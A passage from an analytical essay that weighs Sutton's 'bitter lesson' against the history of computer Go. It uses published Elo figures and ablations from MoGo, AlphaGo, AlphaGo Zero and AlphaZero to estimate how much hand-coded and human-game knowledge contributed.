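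They also used RLGO to choose the moves in the playouts, but MoGo played much worse with these moves than with its hand-written rules. In direct play, RLGO with little randomness beat the hand-written rules in more than 90 per cent of games. But when MoGo searched with 5,000 playouts per move against GNU Go at its lowest level, it won 48.6 per cent of games with the hand-written rules, 9.4 per cent with RLGO's moves and 8.9 per cent with random moves. The researchers also ran 1,000 playouts from each of 200 positions that people had judged, and the hand-written rules gave the most accurate averages.

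Playouts give an accurate average only if the two sides' errors cancel out, so even a strong player gives a wrong average if its errors all favor one side. Hand-coded knowledge therefore won this comparison, but not because it contained a better understanding of Go. Later researchers trained playouts directly for accurate averages. This had some success on small boards and in the program Erica, but others reported that it made their programs weaker.

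The table below shows the gains measured in matches against GNU Go. The last column converts each pair of win rates into Elo points. Gains from different papers are not strictly comparable, because the papers used different versions and levels of GNU Go.

| Addition | Source | Test | Win rate before and after | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules and patterns in playouts | Wang and Gelly | 9×9, 70,000 playouts | 41.2% → 80% | 303 |
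| Hand-written rules and patterns in playouts | Gelly and Silver | 9×9, 3,000 playouts | 1.8% → 23.9% | 489 |
| RAVE | Gelly and Silver | 9×9, 3,000 playouts | 23.9% → 60.5% | 275 |
| Starting values learned by self-play | Gelly and Silver | 9×9, 3,000 playouts | 60.5% → 69% | 65 |
| Patterns weighted from human games, in playouts | Coulom | 9×9, 1.5 minutes a game | 38.2% → 68.2% | 216 |
| The same patterns, for progressive widening | Coulom | 9×9, 1.5 minutes a game | 68.2% → 90.6% | 261 |
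| The same patterns, for progressive widening | Coulom | 19×19, 32 minutes a game | 0% → 37.5% | over 600 |

### How much computation MoGo's patterns were worth

Sutton's argument is about computation, so it helps to convert these gains into the extra computation that would have produced the same improvement. The conversion takes three steps, and Wang and Gelly's paper contains the numbers for all of them.

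The first is to turn win rates into ratings. Solving the Elo formula for the difference $D$ between two players, where $w$ is the expected score, gives

$$D = 400\log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w}$$

MoGo won 41.2 per cent of its games against GNU Go with pure random simulations and 80 per cent with patterns. In Elo terms, it went from 62 points below GNU Go to 241 points above it, a gain of 303 points.

Wang and Gelly measured the gain from computation alone by giving the pure random version more time against the same opponent. It won 26 per cent of games at five seconds a move, 41.8 per cent at 20 seconds and 51.5 per cent at 60 seconds. Going from 5 to 60 seconds, a 12-fold increase or 3.58 doublings, raised its rating by 192 points, about 54 per doubling.

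Dividing one by the other gives the number of doublings that the patterns replaced:

$$\frac{303}{54} \approx 5.6, \qquad 2^{5.6} \approx 50$$

Without its patterns, MoGo would have needed about 50 times as much computation to play as well, some 3.5 million playouts per move instead of 70,000. If the price of computation halves every two years, the version without patterns would take about eleven years to match the original strength of the version with them.

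That figure is rough. A doubling was worth 62 points between 5 and 20 seconds but only 43 between 20 and 60. The lower rate gives a factor of about 130 and the higher rate a factor of about 30. The calculation also extends the trend well beyond 60 seconds, the longest time Wang and Gelly tested, and the five-second result comes from only 100 games.

It also leaves out the time needed to apply the knowledge. Gelly and Silver measured 6,000 playouts a second with random moves and 4,300 with MoGo's rules. At equal time, the program with patterns gets about 30 per cent fewer playouts, and the compute equivalent falls from 50 to roughly 35, which is still a large gain. RLGO's playouts would have been too slow to help even if they had been accurate, because MoGo could run only 150 of them a second. Coulom's matches gave both versions the same time, so his gains already account for the slowdown.

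Adding Go knowledge sometimes slows a program enough to cancel the gain in strength. Chaslot and colleagues added a large set of patterns from professional games to MoGo's tree. At 3,000 playouts per move, the new version won 56 per cent of games against the old one. At two seconds per move it won 50.9 per cent, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, so there was no measurable gain. They then retuned the rest of the program around the patterns, and the retuned version won 55 per cent against the untuned one at equal time. A further change to the formula brought 62 per cent against that version. They did not test whether some of this tuning would also have helped MoGo without the patterns.

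### Did the knowledge lose its value as playouts grew?

Sutton's forecast holds only if the benefit of knowledge shrinks as computation grows. The benefit of MoGo's playout rules does seem to have shrunk, from 489 rating points at 3,000 playouts to 303 at 70,000. But doubling the playouts also helped less at higher playout counts, as Couëtoux and colleagues show by matching MoGo against a version of itself with twice as many playouts.

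| Playouts of the weaker side | 9×9: win rate of the stronger side | Elo gain | 19×19: win rate of the stronger side | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

On the small board, doubling the playouts was worth about 140 points at 3,000 playouts and, by interpolation, a little under 100 at 70,000. This gain fell by about 30 per cent, while the gain from the patterns fell by 38 per cent. The compute equivalent of the patterns therefore stayed nearly the same, meaning that the program without them would always have needed roughly the same multiple of the other's computation. The rating gap narrowed because both programs gained less from extra computation. The narrowing gap fits Sutton's pattern, but the constant multiple does not.

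But the comparison is weak evidence. The two tests used different versions of GNU Go, and the "pure random" program in the test at 70,000 playouts already favoured captures, which would make the measured gain smaller. Neither paper varies the number of playouts while keeping everything else the same.

Chaslot and colleagues tested a rule they later added to MoGo at several thinking times. The rule concerns nakade, in which a surrounded group has one enclosed space and dies if the opponent plays at its vital point. MoGo's playouts often let such groups live. Under the new rule, a player who finds a hole of exactly three empty points in enemy territory plays in the middle of it. On the small board, the version with the rule beat the version without it in 55.8 per cent of games at 5 seconds a move, 60.5 per cent at 15 seconds and 66.2 per cent at 45 seconds. The gain from the rule therefore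 grew with computation, from 40 to 74 to 117 Elo points.

This piece of hand-coded knowledge became more valuable with scale. A likely reason is that a program with few playouts loses games for many reasons, but as playouts increase, its tree handles ordinary tactics and the remaining errors are those that the playouts repeat every time, which more playouts do not average out. The tree would eventually grow deep enough to contain the killing move, but this can take a very long time if the program's estimates direct the search elsewhere.

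Their other experiment of this kind supports Sutton. On the nearly empty board of the opening, patterns match only next to the last move, so MoGo's playouts all developed in much the same way. Chaslot and colleagues made the playouts first pick a random point and play there if it and its eight neighbours were empty. On the full board this made no difference at 10,000 playouts (49.3 per cent), but the changed version won 73.7 per cent at 100,000 and 78.4 per cent at 200,000. Apparently the hand-written patterns had been weakening the program, and more so as computation grew. However, playing in open areas is also sound opening advice, and part of the gain may have come from that.

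In the search tree, the influence of Go knowledge fades by design as playouts accumulate. MoGo relied on expert rules for moves with few playouts, then on RAVE, and finally on the ordinary averages. Chaslot and colleagues had to choose how quickly the rules' influence should fade, and MoGo improved greatly when they added a term proportional to $1/\ln(2+n)$, where $n$ is the number of playouts through the move. This term shrinks by a factor of less than five between 10 playouts and 100,000. A larger tree also always has new positions at its edge with hardly any playouts, so with extra computation the rules still matter, but deeper into the game.

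Developers added Go knowledge as computers got faster. Couëtoux and colleagues recall that in the early days one could build a strong Monte Carlo program without any Go expertise, but by 2013 they called human expertise "now critical". Zen, one of the two strongest programs, was moving towards playouts that used more knowledge. *Temporal Difference Search in Computer Go*, which Sutton co-wrote with Silver and Müller, lists domain-specific knowledge among the means the strongest programs used to cope with the full board.

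Developers' choices are weaker evidence than a controlled test. They competed in tournaments every year, so a rule that added 50 points now was more useful to them than a method that might work better in ten years. Sutton complains of this short-term incentive. Developers also tended to publish the rules that worked. Most of the measurements come from the small board, and the figures for knowledge at different scales come almost entirely from one program, MoGo.

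The full-board figures in the table suggest that these programs were becoming less able to benefit from more computation, even with their knowledge. Couëtoux and colleagues describe classes of positions where more computation did not help, such as races in which two groups try to capture each other and the order of many moves makes no difference. People see that the order is irrelevant and count the moves, while the search tries one order after another. By the end of 2013 the best programs played at the level of a 6 dan amateur, about four handicap stones behind the top professionals. Couëtoux and colleagues concluded that the key bottleneck was still the encoding of human expertise. AlphaGo provided a test of that conclusion within three years, and its playouts also used small patterns with weights from human games.

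## What human knowledge went into the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol?

AlphaGo kept the tree search and playouts of earlier Monte Carlo programs, and DeepMind added two deep neural networks. The policy network assigns a probability to each possible next move, and the value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. Silver and colleagues published detailed measurements of how much the program's parts contributed to its strength, but they tested the version that played Fan Hui.

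### Four rounds of training

DeepMind first trained a 13-layer policy network on human games. It took 29.4 million positions from the 160,000 amateur games, set one million aside for testing and used the rest for training. In each position, training raised the probability that the network gave to the move the human had played. This took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors. The network that AlphaGo later used in matches ranked the human's move first in 55.4 per cent of the test positions. The best result from other research groups at the time was 44.4 per cent.

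This network takes about 3 milliseconds to choose a move, far too slow for playouts, so DeepMind trained a second, much cruder policy that takes 2 microseconds. It has the same form as Coulom's 2007 pattern model, with a learned weight for each feature of a move. Nearly all of its roughly 110,000 features are small patterns of stones and liberties around either the candidate move or the opponent's last move. Others encode common sense, such as saving stones from capture, playing next to the previous move, and making nakade moves. The weights come from 8 million positions from another online server, Tygem. The playout policy predicts the human move only 24.2 per cent of the time.

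In the third round, a copy of the human-trained policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, the program adjusted the network's weights $\rho$ for every move $a_t$ played in position $s_t$:

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

Here $p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the network gave the move, and $z_t$ is +1 if the player who made it won and −1 if that player lost. The winner's moves become more probable and the loser's less probable. After 1.28 million games, which took 50 graphics processors one day, the new network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the human-trained one, a lead of at least 240 Elo points. Without searching, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 playouts per move.

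DeepMind trained the value network last. Its first attempt used the human games and failed because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised the results of whole games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated more than 30 million games by self-play and trained the network on a single position from each, which brought the errors to 0.226 and 0.234. The human games contained plenty of examples of how to choose a move, but their 160,000 results were too few to learn how to judge a position, and only self-play could supply enough.

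Even here, human play had some influence. In each of the 30 million games, the human-trained network played up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one random move, and the network from the third round, itself descended from the human-trained one, played out the rest. So the value network learned to judge positions that arose mostly from imitating people.

Training the value network took another week on 50 graphics processors. The three large networks took 29 days to train, not counting the generation of the 30 million games, and 21 of those days were spent learning from human games.

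### How the search combined the parts

The search grows a tree much as the earlier programs did, but the policy network tells it where to look. In position $s$ the program follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$, $N$ and $c$ play the same roles as in UCT, and DeepMind set $c$ to 5. The sum runs over all moves from the position. The new term is $P(s,a)$, the probability from the human-trained policy network.

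The older UCT formula gives all untried moves the same bonus. AlphaGo's bonus is proportional to $P$, the network's estimate of how likely a strong human is to play the move. If two moves have the same average result so far, the program picks the one with the larger $P/(1+N)$, where $N$ is the number of times it has tried the move. Over time, it therefore divides its attempts in proportion to $P$. If the network gives one move 40 per cent and the other 1 per cent, the first gets about 40 times as many attempts, until the results begin to differ.

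When the search reaches the edge of the tree at position $s_L$, it evaluates the position in two ways and averages them:

$$V(s_L) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v_\theta(s_L) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,z_L$$

The first term is the value network's estimate, and the second is the result of one playout. Because the policy network is slow, a third policy first supplies placeholder probabilities for each new position. This policy resembles the playout policy but has about 32,000 more features.

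AlphaGo lacks several familiar aids. It has no opening book, whereas Many Faces had tens of thousands of joseki moves, and it does not use progressive widening. It also does not use RAVE, which credits a move with playouts in which it came later, because Silver and colleagues found no extra benefit from it once the policy network supplied the probabilities.

| Part of AlphaGo | Where its content came from | Kind |
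|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Nothing specific to Go except the rules | General method |
| Policy network used in the search | 28.4 million positions from human games | Knowledge from human games, acquired by a general method |
| Playout policy | Features chosen by programmers, weights from 8 million human positions | Hand-coded knowledge and knowledge from human games |
| Self-play policy network, used only in training | The human-trained network, then 1.28 million games against itself | General method applied to knowledge from human games |
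| Value network | 30 million self-play games | General method, with indirect influence from human games |
| Most of the 48 input planes | Facts about liberties, captures and ladders that the program calculates for the network | Hand-coded knowledge |
| Convolution and the eight equivalent orientations of the board | The designers | Structural assumptions |

Silver and colleagues did not test AlphaGo without convolution. Marcus wrote that he would be astonished if a version without convolution, or something with a similar function, played as well after comparable training time. His expectation is reasonable, but the published experiments on AlphaGo neither support nor contradict it.

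### What the Go features were worth

The networks receive a position as 48 planes of 19 by 19 numbers. Eleven planes show the stones and how recently each was played, and eight give the number of liberties of each string. Another 24 describe what a move at each point would do: how many enemy stones it would capture, how many of the player's own stones it would expose to capture, and how many liberties the new string would have. Two planes mark successful ladder captures and ladder escapes, and one marks sensible moves. The last two are constant, one of them all zeros, and carry no information about the position.

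Silver and colleagues say that these features, apart from the ladder planes, come directly from the rules. That is right in the sense that a program can calculate liberties and captures without any advice about strategy, but a programmer has to know that these facts are worth calculating. The ladder planes go further, because the program runs a small separate search for each point and gives the network the result.

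In the main text, Silver and colleagues report 57.0 per cent accuracy with all the features and 55.7 per cent with only the board and the move history. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the network with all the features had 256 pattern detectors (filters) in each layer and the other had 192. AlphaGo used neither network in matches. Both average their answer over all eight orientations of the board, which takes eight times as long. When the program searched with the 57.0 per cent network, it won only 5 per cent of its games against the normal AlphaGo.

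A fairer comparison uses networks of the same size, without the averaging. The win rates below are against AlphaGo's own network, which had all 48 planes.

| Input to the network | Accuracy on human moves | Win rate without search | Win rate with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stones only (4 planes) | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |
| Stones and move history (12 planes) | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
| The same plus liberties (20 planes) | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
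| All 48 planes | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

The Go features raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, but they mattered more in games. A win rate of 34 per cent corresponds to a deficit of about 115 Elo points, so the 36 additional planes were worth about that much when the search used the network. The liberty planes alone did not improve accuracy, yet the network won more games with them, so accuracy at predicting human moves is an unreliable guide to strength.

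The move history raised accuracy by 7.1 points, far more than the Go features did. People often answer near the opponent's last move, so the history helps a network predict their moves by giving it information about human habits as well as about the position.

Silver and colleagues also rated AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, so the 115 points can be converted into computation. AlphaGo had a rating of 2890 on a single machine with 8 graphics processors, 2937 on many machines with 64, and 3079 on many machines with 112. Adding 115 points to 2890 gives 3005, which falls between the last two ratings, so the features improved AlphaGo about as much as using 8 to 14 times as many graphics processors during play. This estimate is crude because it combines a head-to-head match with ratings from a separate tournament, but it suggests that the human knowledge in the features mattered.

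The features look less important if the computation is used for a bigger network instead. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a much deeper network of a newer design on the same human games, using only the stones and the recent history as input. It predicted 60.4 per cent of human moves, more than any of the 2016 networks did with all the features. This is the pattern Sutton describes, although the experiment does not show whether the features would have helped the deeper network too.

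### Why the weaker network guided the search better

DeepMind had two policy networks that could guide AlphaGo's search, one trained on human games and one improved by self-play. The self-play network beat the other in more than four games out of five, but AlphaGo played better when the network trained on human games guided the search. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play training pushes a network towards the single best move.

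The selection formula shows why this could matter. If a network puts 90 per cent on one move and 1 per cent on the alternative, the search tries the favourite 90 times as often while their results are equal. When the favourite is a mistake, the search takes a long time to find the better move. If the network gives the two moves 40 and 20 per cent, the search wastes some effort on weaker moves but recovers quickly. MoGo had earlier had a similar problem, when using moves from the stronger player RLGO made its playouts worse.

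The human-trained network's better performance in the search is the clearest sign in the 2016 work that human games supplied something self-play had not, but the evidence is limited. Silver and colleagues don't report how much better it did, and their explanation is a conjecture. The self-play network had also started as a copy of the human-trained one, so both had learned from people. DeepMind had then trained the self-play network to win games without searching, rather than to propose moves for a search. A self-play method that trained it to propose those moves might have done better than the human-trained network.

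The value network, however, made AlphaGo stronger when trained on games by the self-play network than when trained on games by the human-trained network. So the final program chose which moves to consider with a network trained on human games, and evaluated the resulting positions with one trained on self-play games.

### What happened when DeepMind removed a part

Silver and colleagues also ran a tournament between AlphaGo and versions of it with parts missing. Each ran on the single-machine AlphaGo's hardware, with five seconds per move. In the versions without the policy network, the placeholder policy's patterns guided the search instead.

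| Version | Guide for the search | Evaluation | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AlphaGo | Policy network | Value network and playouts | 2890 |
| No value network | Policy network | Playouts | 2416 |
| No playouts | Policy network | Value network | 2177 |
| No policy network | Patterns | Value network and playouts | 2077 |
| Value network only | Patterns | Value network | 1655 |
| Policy network only | No search | None | 1517 |
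| Playouts only | Patterns | Playouts | 1457 |

Crazy Stone, the strongest of the other programs, was rated 1929 in the same pool. Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points, removing the playouts lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. These losses do not add up to the total because each part can make up for some of what another lacks. Playouts and the value network seem to make different mistakes. The value network estimates how a game between strong players would end, while a playout gives the exact result of a game between weak players.

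AlphaGo without its value network contained nothing learned from self-play, because self-play affected the final program only through that network. It still had tree search, a policy network that imitated human moves, and playouts whose weights came from human games. It was rated 2416, 487 points above Crazy Stone, and won 98 per cent of its games against that program. Most of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs therefore did not depend on self-play. Sutton's paragraph on Go mentions learning a value function by self-play but not learning to choose moves from human games, which contributed more in this version of AlphaGo.

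The human-trained network was strong even without search. Its rating of 1517 was higher than Pachi's 1298 and Fuego's 1148, although both programs ran at least 100,000 playouts per move. Adding search and playouts to the same network raised its rating by 899 points.

But the 813 points for the policy network measure the gain from a better learning method, not the value of human games. The patterns that replaced it came from a model that scores moves by features and presumably learned its weights from human games, as the playout policy did. A deep network trained for three weeks on 50 processors learned much more from human play than a list of patterns could. The human examples were available to everyone, and the gain came from a general method with more computation, as Sutton would predict.

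The 2016 paper does not test a version of AlphaGo built without human games. Every version in its table includes either a network or a set of patterns that imitates human play.

More hardware could not easily have replaced the networks. Giving the full AlphaGo 280 graphics processors instead of 8, and 40 times as many ordinary processors, added 278 points, about a third of what the policy network contributed. The returns also shrank as hardware was added. Going from one graphics processor to two added 557 points, but going from four to eight added only 40, and from 176 to 280 only 28.

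### What changed before the match with Lee Sedol

The larger version, which beat Fan Hui, ran on 176 graphics processors spread over many machines. For the match with Lee, DeepMind used 48 tensor processing units, Google's chips for neural networks. It also enlarged the policy and value networks, using 256 filters in each layer, and trained them for longer.

It also changed how the value network learned. The network now trained on fast games that the whole AlphaGo program, search included, played against itself, instead of games that a policy network played without searching. DeepMind repeated this several times, so that each better value network produced better games for training the next one. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues call this a first step towards the method of AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games.

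AlphaGo Master, a later version, used the same playouts and hand-made input features as the version that beat Lee Sedol, so the Lee version still had both. The Lee version's policy network was also still first trained on human moves.

On DeepMind's 2017 rating scale, the Fan Hui version was rated 3144 and the Lee Sedol version 3739. The 595-point gap gives the Lee Sedol version an expected score of 97 per cent against the earlier one. DeepMind did not publish a breakdown of this gain, but the 2016 experiments give some hints. Widening the policy network from 192 to 256 filters had raised the win rate inside the search only to 55 per cent, a gain of about 35 points, and the last increase in hardware had added 28. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the value network's new training and larger size. If so, the 474 points measured on the Fan Hui version understate what self-play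 contributed to the program that beat Lee.

### Scaled learning, or human play with search on top?

Many accounts of the match treat AlphaGo as a machine that taught itself. In *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, Lyre (2019) says its ability to learn by itself is the crucial difference between it and Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov with an evaluation containing grandmasters' knowledge. In *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*, an ITPro article marking ten years since the match, the consultant Jeff Watkins says AlphaGo showed that systems trained through self-improvement could outperform elite humans.

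Nobody wrote AlphaGo's evaluation by hand, and human games were not enough to train it. Self-play made the evaluation possible and kept improving it up to the Lee match. Hand-coded features added about 115 Elo points, a small part of the single-machine version's 961-point lead over Crazy Stone. DeepMind also dropped specialised techniques that earlier programs had needed. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee went against long-standing Go wisdom and turned out to be decisive, which is hard to explain as simple imitation.

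AlphaGo used human knowledge in every game, as well as in the initial training phase that Lyre describes. The human-trained network decided which moves the search tried first, and the playouts, which made up half of each evaluation, also followed weights learned from people. AlphaGo learned how people play through supervised learning, in which it copied labelled examples. This stage, which the ITPro article wrongly describes as reinforcement learning, took most of the reported training time.

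AlphaGo's dependence on human games is a more serious difficulty for Sutton than Marcus's description of the AlphaGo family as a "deeply structured hybrid" of neural networks and tree search, since Sutton welcomes both methods. The version without self-play learning was already much stronger than every earlier program, and the search worked better with the policy trained on human games than with the one trained by self-play.

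AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. It used its computation to judge each position well, relying on networks that had taken a great deal of computation to train. The result therefore supports Sutton's claim about learning more directly than his claim about search.

Silver and colleagues say they started with human games because these provide fast, efficient learning with immediate feedback. The games may have only saved time, or self-play may have needed them to get started. The 2016 experiments don't show which, because DeepMind never trained that version from random play.

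## What happened when the human knowledge was taken out?

In October 2017, DeepMind published results for AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from random play and learned only from games against itself. It used no hand-coded Go features or playouts, and it became far stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. So self-play does not need human games to get started. It is harder to tell whether human knowledge had been holding AlphaGo back, because DeepMind also changed the network and the training method.

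### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks. AlphaGo Zero has a single network that does both jobs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The input $s$ contains only the stones on the board, now and over the last few moves. The output $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for every move, and the output $v$ estimates the result from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The network's weights, $\theta$, start out random, so at first both outputs are noise. Silver and colleagues describe three processes that then run at the same time.

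1. The best network so far plays against itself. Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, each of which goes down the tree to a new position and evaluates it. The program selects moves with AlphaGo's formula but evaluates new positions with $v$ alone. The search ends with a probability $\pi_a$ for each move $a$, proportional to $N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$, where $N$ is the number of times the search tried the move. For the first 30 moves $\tau$ is 1, so the program plays each move with a probability proportional to its number of tries, which keeps the games varied. After that $\tau$ is close to 0, and the program plays the move with the most tries.
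2. Training adjusts the weights, using positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games.
3. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network plays 400 games against the best one. If it wins more than 55 per cent, it takes over and generates the games from then on, 25,000 at a time.

For each position, the program stores the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the game's eventual result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training reduces the loss

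$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ penalises wrong forecasts of the result. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player won, this term is 0.64. The term with the logarithm is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. If the search divided its tries 70 to 30 between two moves, this term is 0.69 when the network's probabilities are 50 to 50 and 0.61 when they are 70 to 30. The last term, with $c$ set to 0.0001, keeps the weights small so that the network does not simply memorise its games.

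The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network proposes by itself. It looks several moves past each proposal and puts less computation into the ones that turn out badly. Training the network to propose the moves the search selected therefore improves the network, which improves the next search.

The rules are the only outside information about Go in the training loop, and they determine who won each finished game. At first, the network can probably learn only about positions near the end of a game, where the result is nearly settled. Once it judges those well, a search from slightly earlier positions can reach them and get useful values, so the network learns to judge the earlier positions too, and so on back towards the opening.

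This method also avoids a weakness of AlphaGo's self-play network, which seems to have concentrated too much on a single move to guide the search well. AlphaGo Zero's network learns how the search divided its effort among all the moves, so it still gives weight to a good second choice.

### Self-play against human games

The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, about 30 times the number of human games used to train AlphaGo. The network had 20 residual blocks, which are groups of convolution layers with a shortcut that lets the input bypass them. The second run also started from random play, but used 40 blocks and produced 29 million games in 40 days.

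The program's Elo rating rose smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier research had suggested. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of life and death and of territory. It rediscovered joseki that professionals use and later dropped some of them for variations of its own. It learned ladders surprisingly late. After 36 hours its rating passed that of the version that had beaten Lee.

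For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on the amateur games that AlphaGo had learned from. This network predicted 60.4 per cent of human moves and was the stronger player at first. The self-taught AlphaGo Zero predicted human moves less well, but it overtook the other network within 24 hours and ended up much stronger. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a different strategy from the one people use.

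A more mundane explanation is that the two networks learned from very different data. The human games were a fixed collection by players of a fixed strength, whereas the self-play games improved as the program did. The training targets also differed. For a human game, the target gave all the probability to the move the person had played, even if another was just as good. For a self-play game, the target divided the probability among the moves based on 1,600 simulations.

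At this scale, then, the human games saved less than a day of training. But the comparison was between imitation alone and self-play alone, so it left out programs that start by imitating people and then improve by self-play, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did.

### Why the program beat the Lee Sedol version so heavily

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, with two hours of thinking time for each side, as in the match in Seoul. It won 100 games to none while running on 4 tensor processing units against its opponent's 48. Its true win rate against that version was therefore very probably above 97 per cent, equivalent to a lead of at least 600 Elo points.

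*New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (Axios, 2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who wrote the commentary that accompanied the result. He said the result suggests that programs based on reinforcement learning can perform "much better than those that rely on human expertise". That is true of these two programs, but they also differed in other ways.

To measure what the new network design contributed, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games and gave each one AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing the older convolutional design with residual blocks added more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more, partly because one network runs faster than two, but mainly, they think, because learning both tasks gives the network a representation that serves several purposes. All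 four networks learned from the same games, so human knowledge had nothing to do with these gains.

The ratings of the finished programs support the same conclusion. Each program had five seconds per move, and this version of AlphaGo Zero had trained for 40 days.

| Program | Human knowledge it used | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None from human games or hand-coded features | 5185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games at the start of training, hand-coded features, playouts | 4858 |
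| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | The same | 3739 |
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | The same | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | None from human games or hand-coded features | 3055 |

AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. It used the same network design, search and training loop as AlphaGo Zero, but it kept the Lee version's hand-coded features and playouts and started by learning from human games. It was 1,119 Elo points stronger than the Lee version, about three quarters of AlphaGo Zero's lead of 1,446. So most of the improvement did not require removing any human knowledge.

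### AlphaGo Master as a control

The remaining 327 points, equivalent to an expected score of 87 per cent, are the best available measure of the effect of the human knowledge at this level. In a 100-game match with two hours for each side, AlphaGo Zero won 89 to 11. Allowing for chance, that result puts its lead between about 260 and 470 points.

This comparison is the closest thing to a controlled test in DeepMind's published work, but it has several confounds. If the two programs had been alike in everything else, the result would mean that human knowledge made Master weaker, and Sutton's "irrelevant, or worse" would be true of both the features and the games.

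Network size is the most important difference. AlphaGo Zero had 40 residual blocks in this match. Silver and colleagues say that Master had the same architecture, but they do not give its number of blocks. If Master had 20 blocks, as in the three-day run, the larger network could account for much of the gap, since a change in network design alone had added more than 600 Elo points.

A smaller concern is whether Master and AlphaGo Zero trained for the same length of time. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, surpassed the Lee version of AlphaGo after eight hours of training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports in a footnote that Master and AlphaGo Zero each trained for about 100 times as long. That is about 33 days, reasonably close to AlphaGo Zero's 40, but the figure is too rough to show whether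 the two programs played the same number of games.

The match also tests three removals at once, because AlphaGo Zero had no human games, hand-coded features or playouts. Each removal may have had a different effect. Removing playouts lowered the 2016 AlphaGo's rating by 713 points. But with a much better value network, averaging in crude simulated games could easily make the evaluation worse. In that case, playouts would explain part of Master's deficit, and the human games might have been harmless.

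DeepMind reports one finished program of each kind. A second run of either might have come out stronger or weaker, and AlphaGo Zero benefited from coming later. Its developers had tuned its search settings on the network from the three-day run before they started the 40-day run. To find out which of these factors mattered, someone would have to train several networks of the same size for the same number of games, adding one kind of human knowledge to each.

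The match shows that any advantage Master got from its human knowledge was smaller than the advantage AlphaGo Zero got from the other differences between them. A program therefore doesn't need human knowledge to reach the highest level. The match doesn't show whether the same knowledge would still help a program with AlphaGo Zero's network and training.

### What AlphaGo Zero still contained

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that remained in AlphaGo Zero. Anyone applying the method to another game would have to replace it.

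1. The rules. The program uses them to find the legal moves, to work out the position after each move in its search, and to score finished games. A game ends when both players pass, or after 722 moves.
2. A scoring method known as Tromp–Taylor, which counts each side's stones and the empty areas that touch only that side. Human scoring requires the players to agree on which groups are dead, and a program that starts from random play cannot do that.
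3. The shape of the board. The network receives the position as a 19-by-19 image.
4. Symmetry. As with AlphaGo, DeepMind used rotated and reflected copies of each position in training and in the search. The program also always represents the board from the point of view of the player to move, because apart from komi the rules are the same for both colours.

The list is short compared with the knowledge built into earlier programs. It omits even the rule against filling one's own eyes, which, according to Silver and colleagues, all previous programs had used. AlphaGo Zero had to learn not to fill its own eyes.

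The list omits some human choices. DeepMind took the network design from image recognition. It also used an automatic procedure to choose the search settings with which AlphaGo Zero played best against itself. No person supplied Go advice in this step, but the settings were tuned to Go.

### AlphaZero: three games and no symmetry

A few weeks later, DeepMind applied a more general version of the method, AlphaZero, to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero used the same algorithm, network design and settings for all three games. The only exception was the random noise that makes the program try unusual moves during training, which DeepMind scaled to the number of legal moves in each game. AlphaZero played its training games with the latest network, without first requiring it to beat the previous one.

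DeepMind had to drop the built-in symmetry from AlphaZero because a chess position is not equivalent to its mirror image or its rotation. For instance, pawns move in only one direction, and castling differs on the two sides. AlphaZero therefore treated the eight orientations of a Go position as eight unrelated positions. This tested whether a Go program needs built-in symmetry, which Marcus had counted among AlphaGo Zero's innate machinery.

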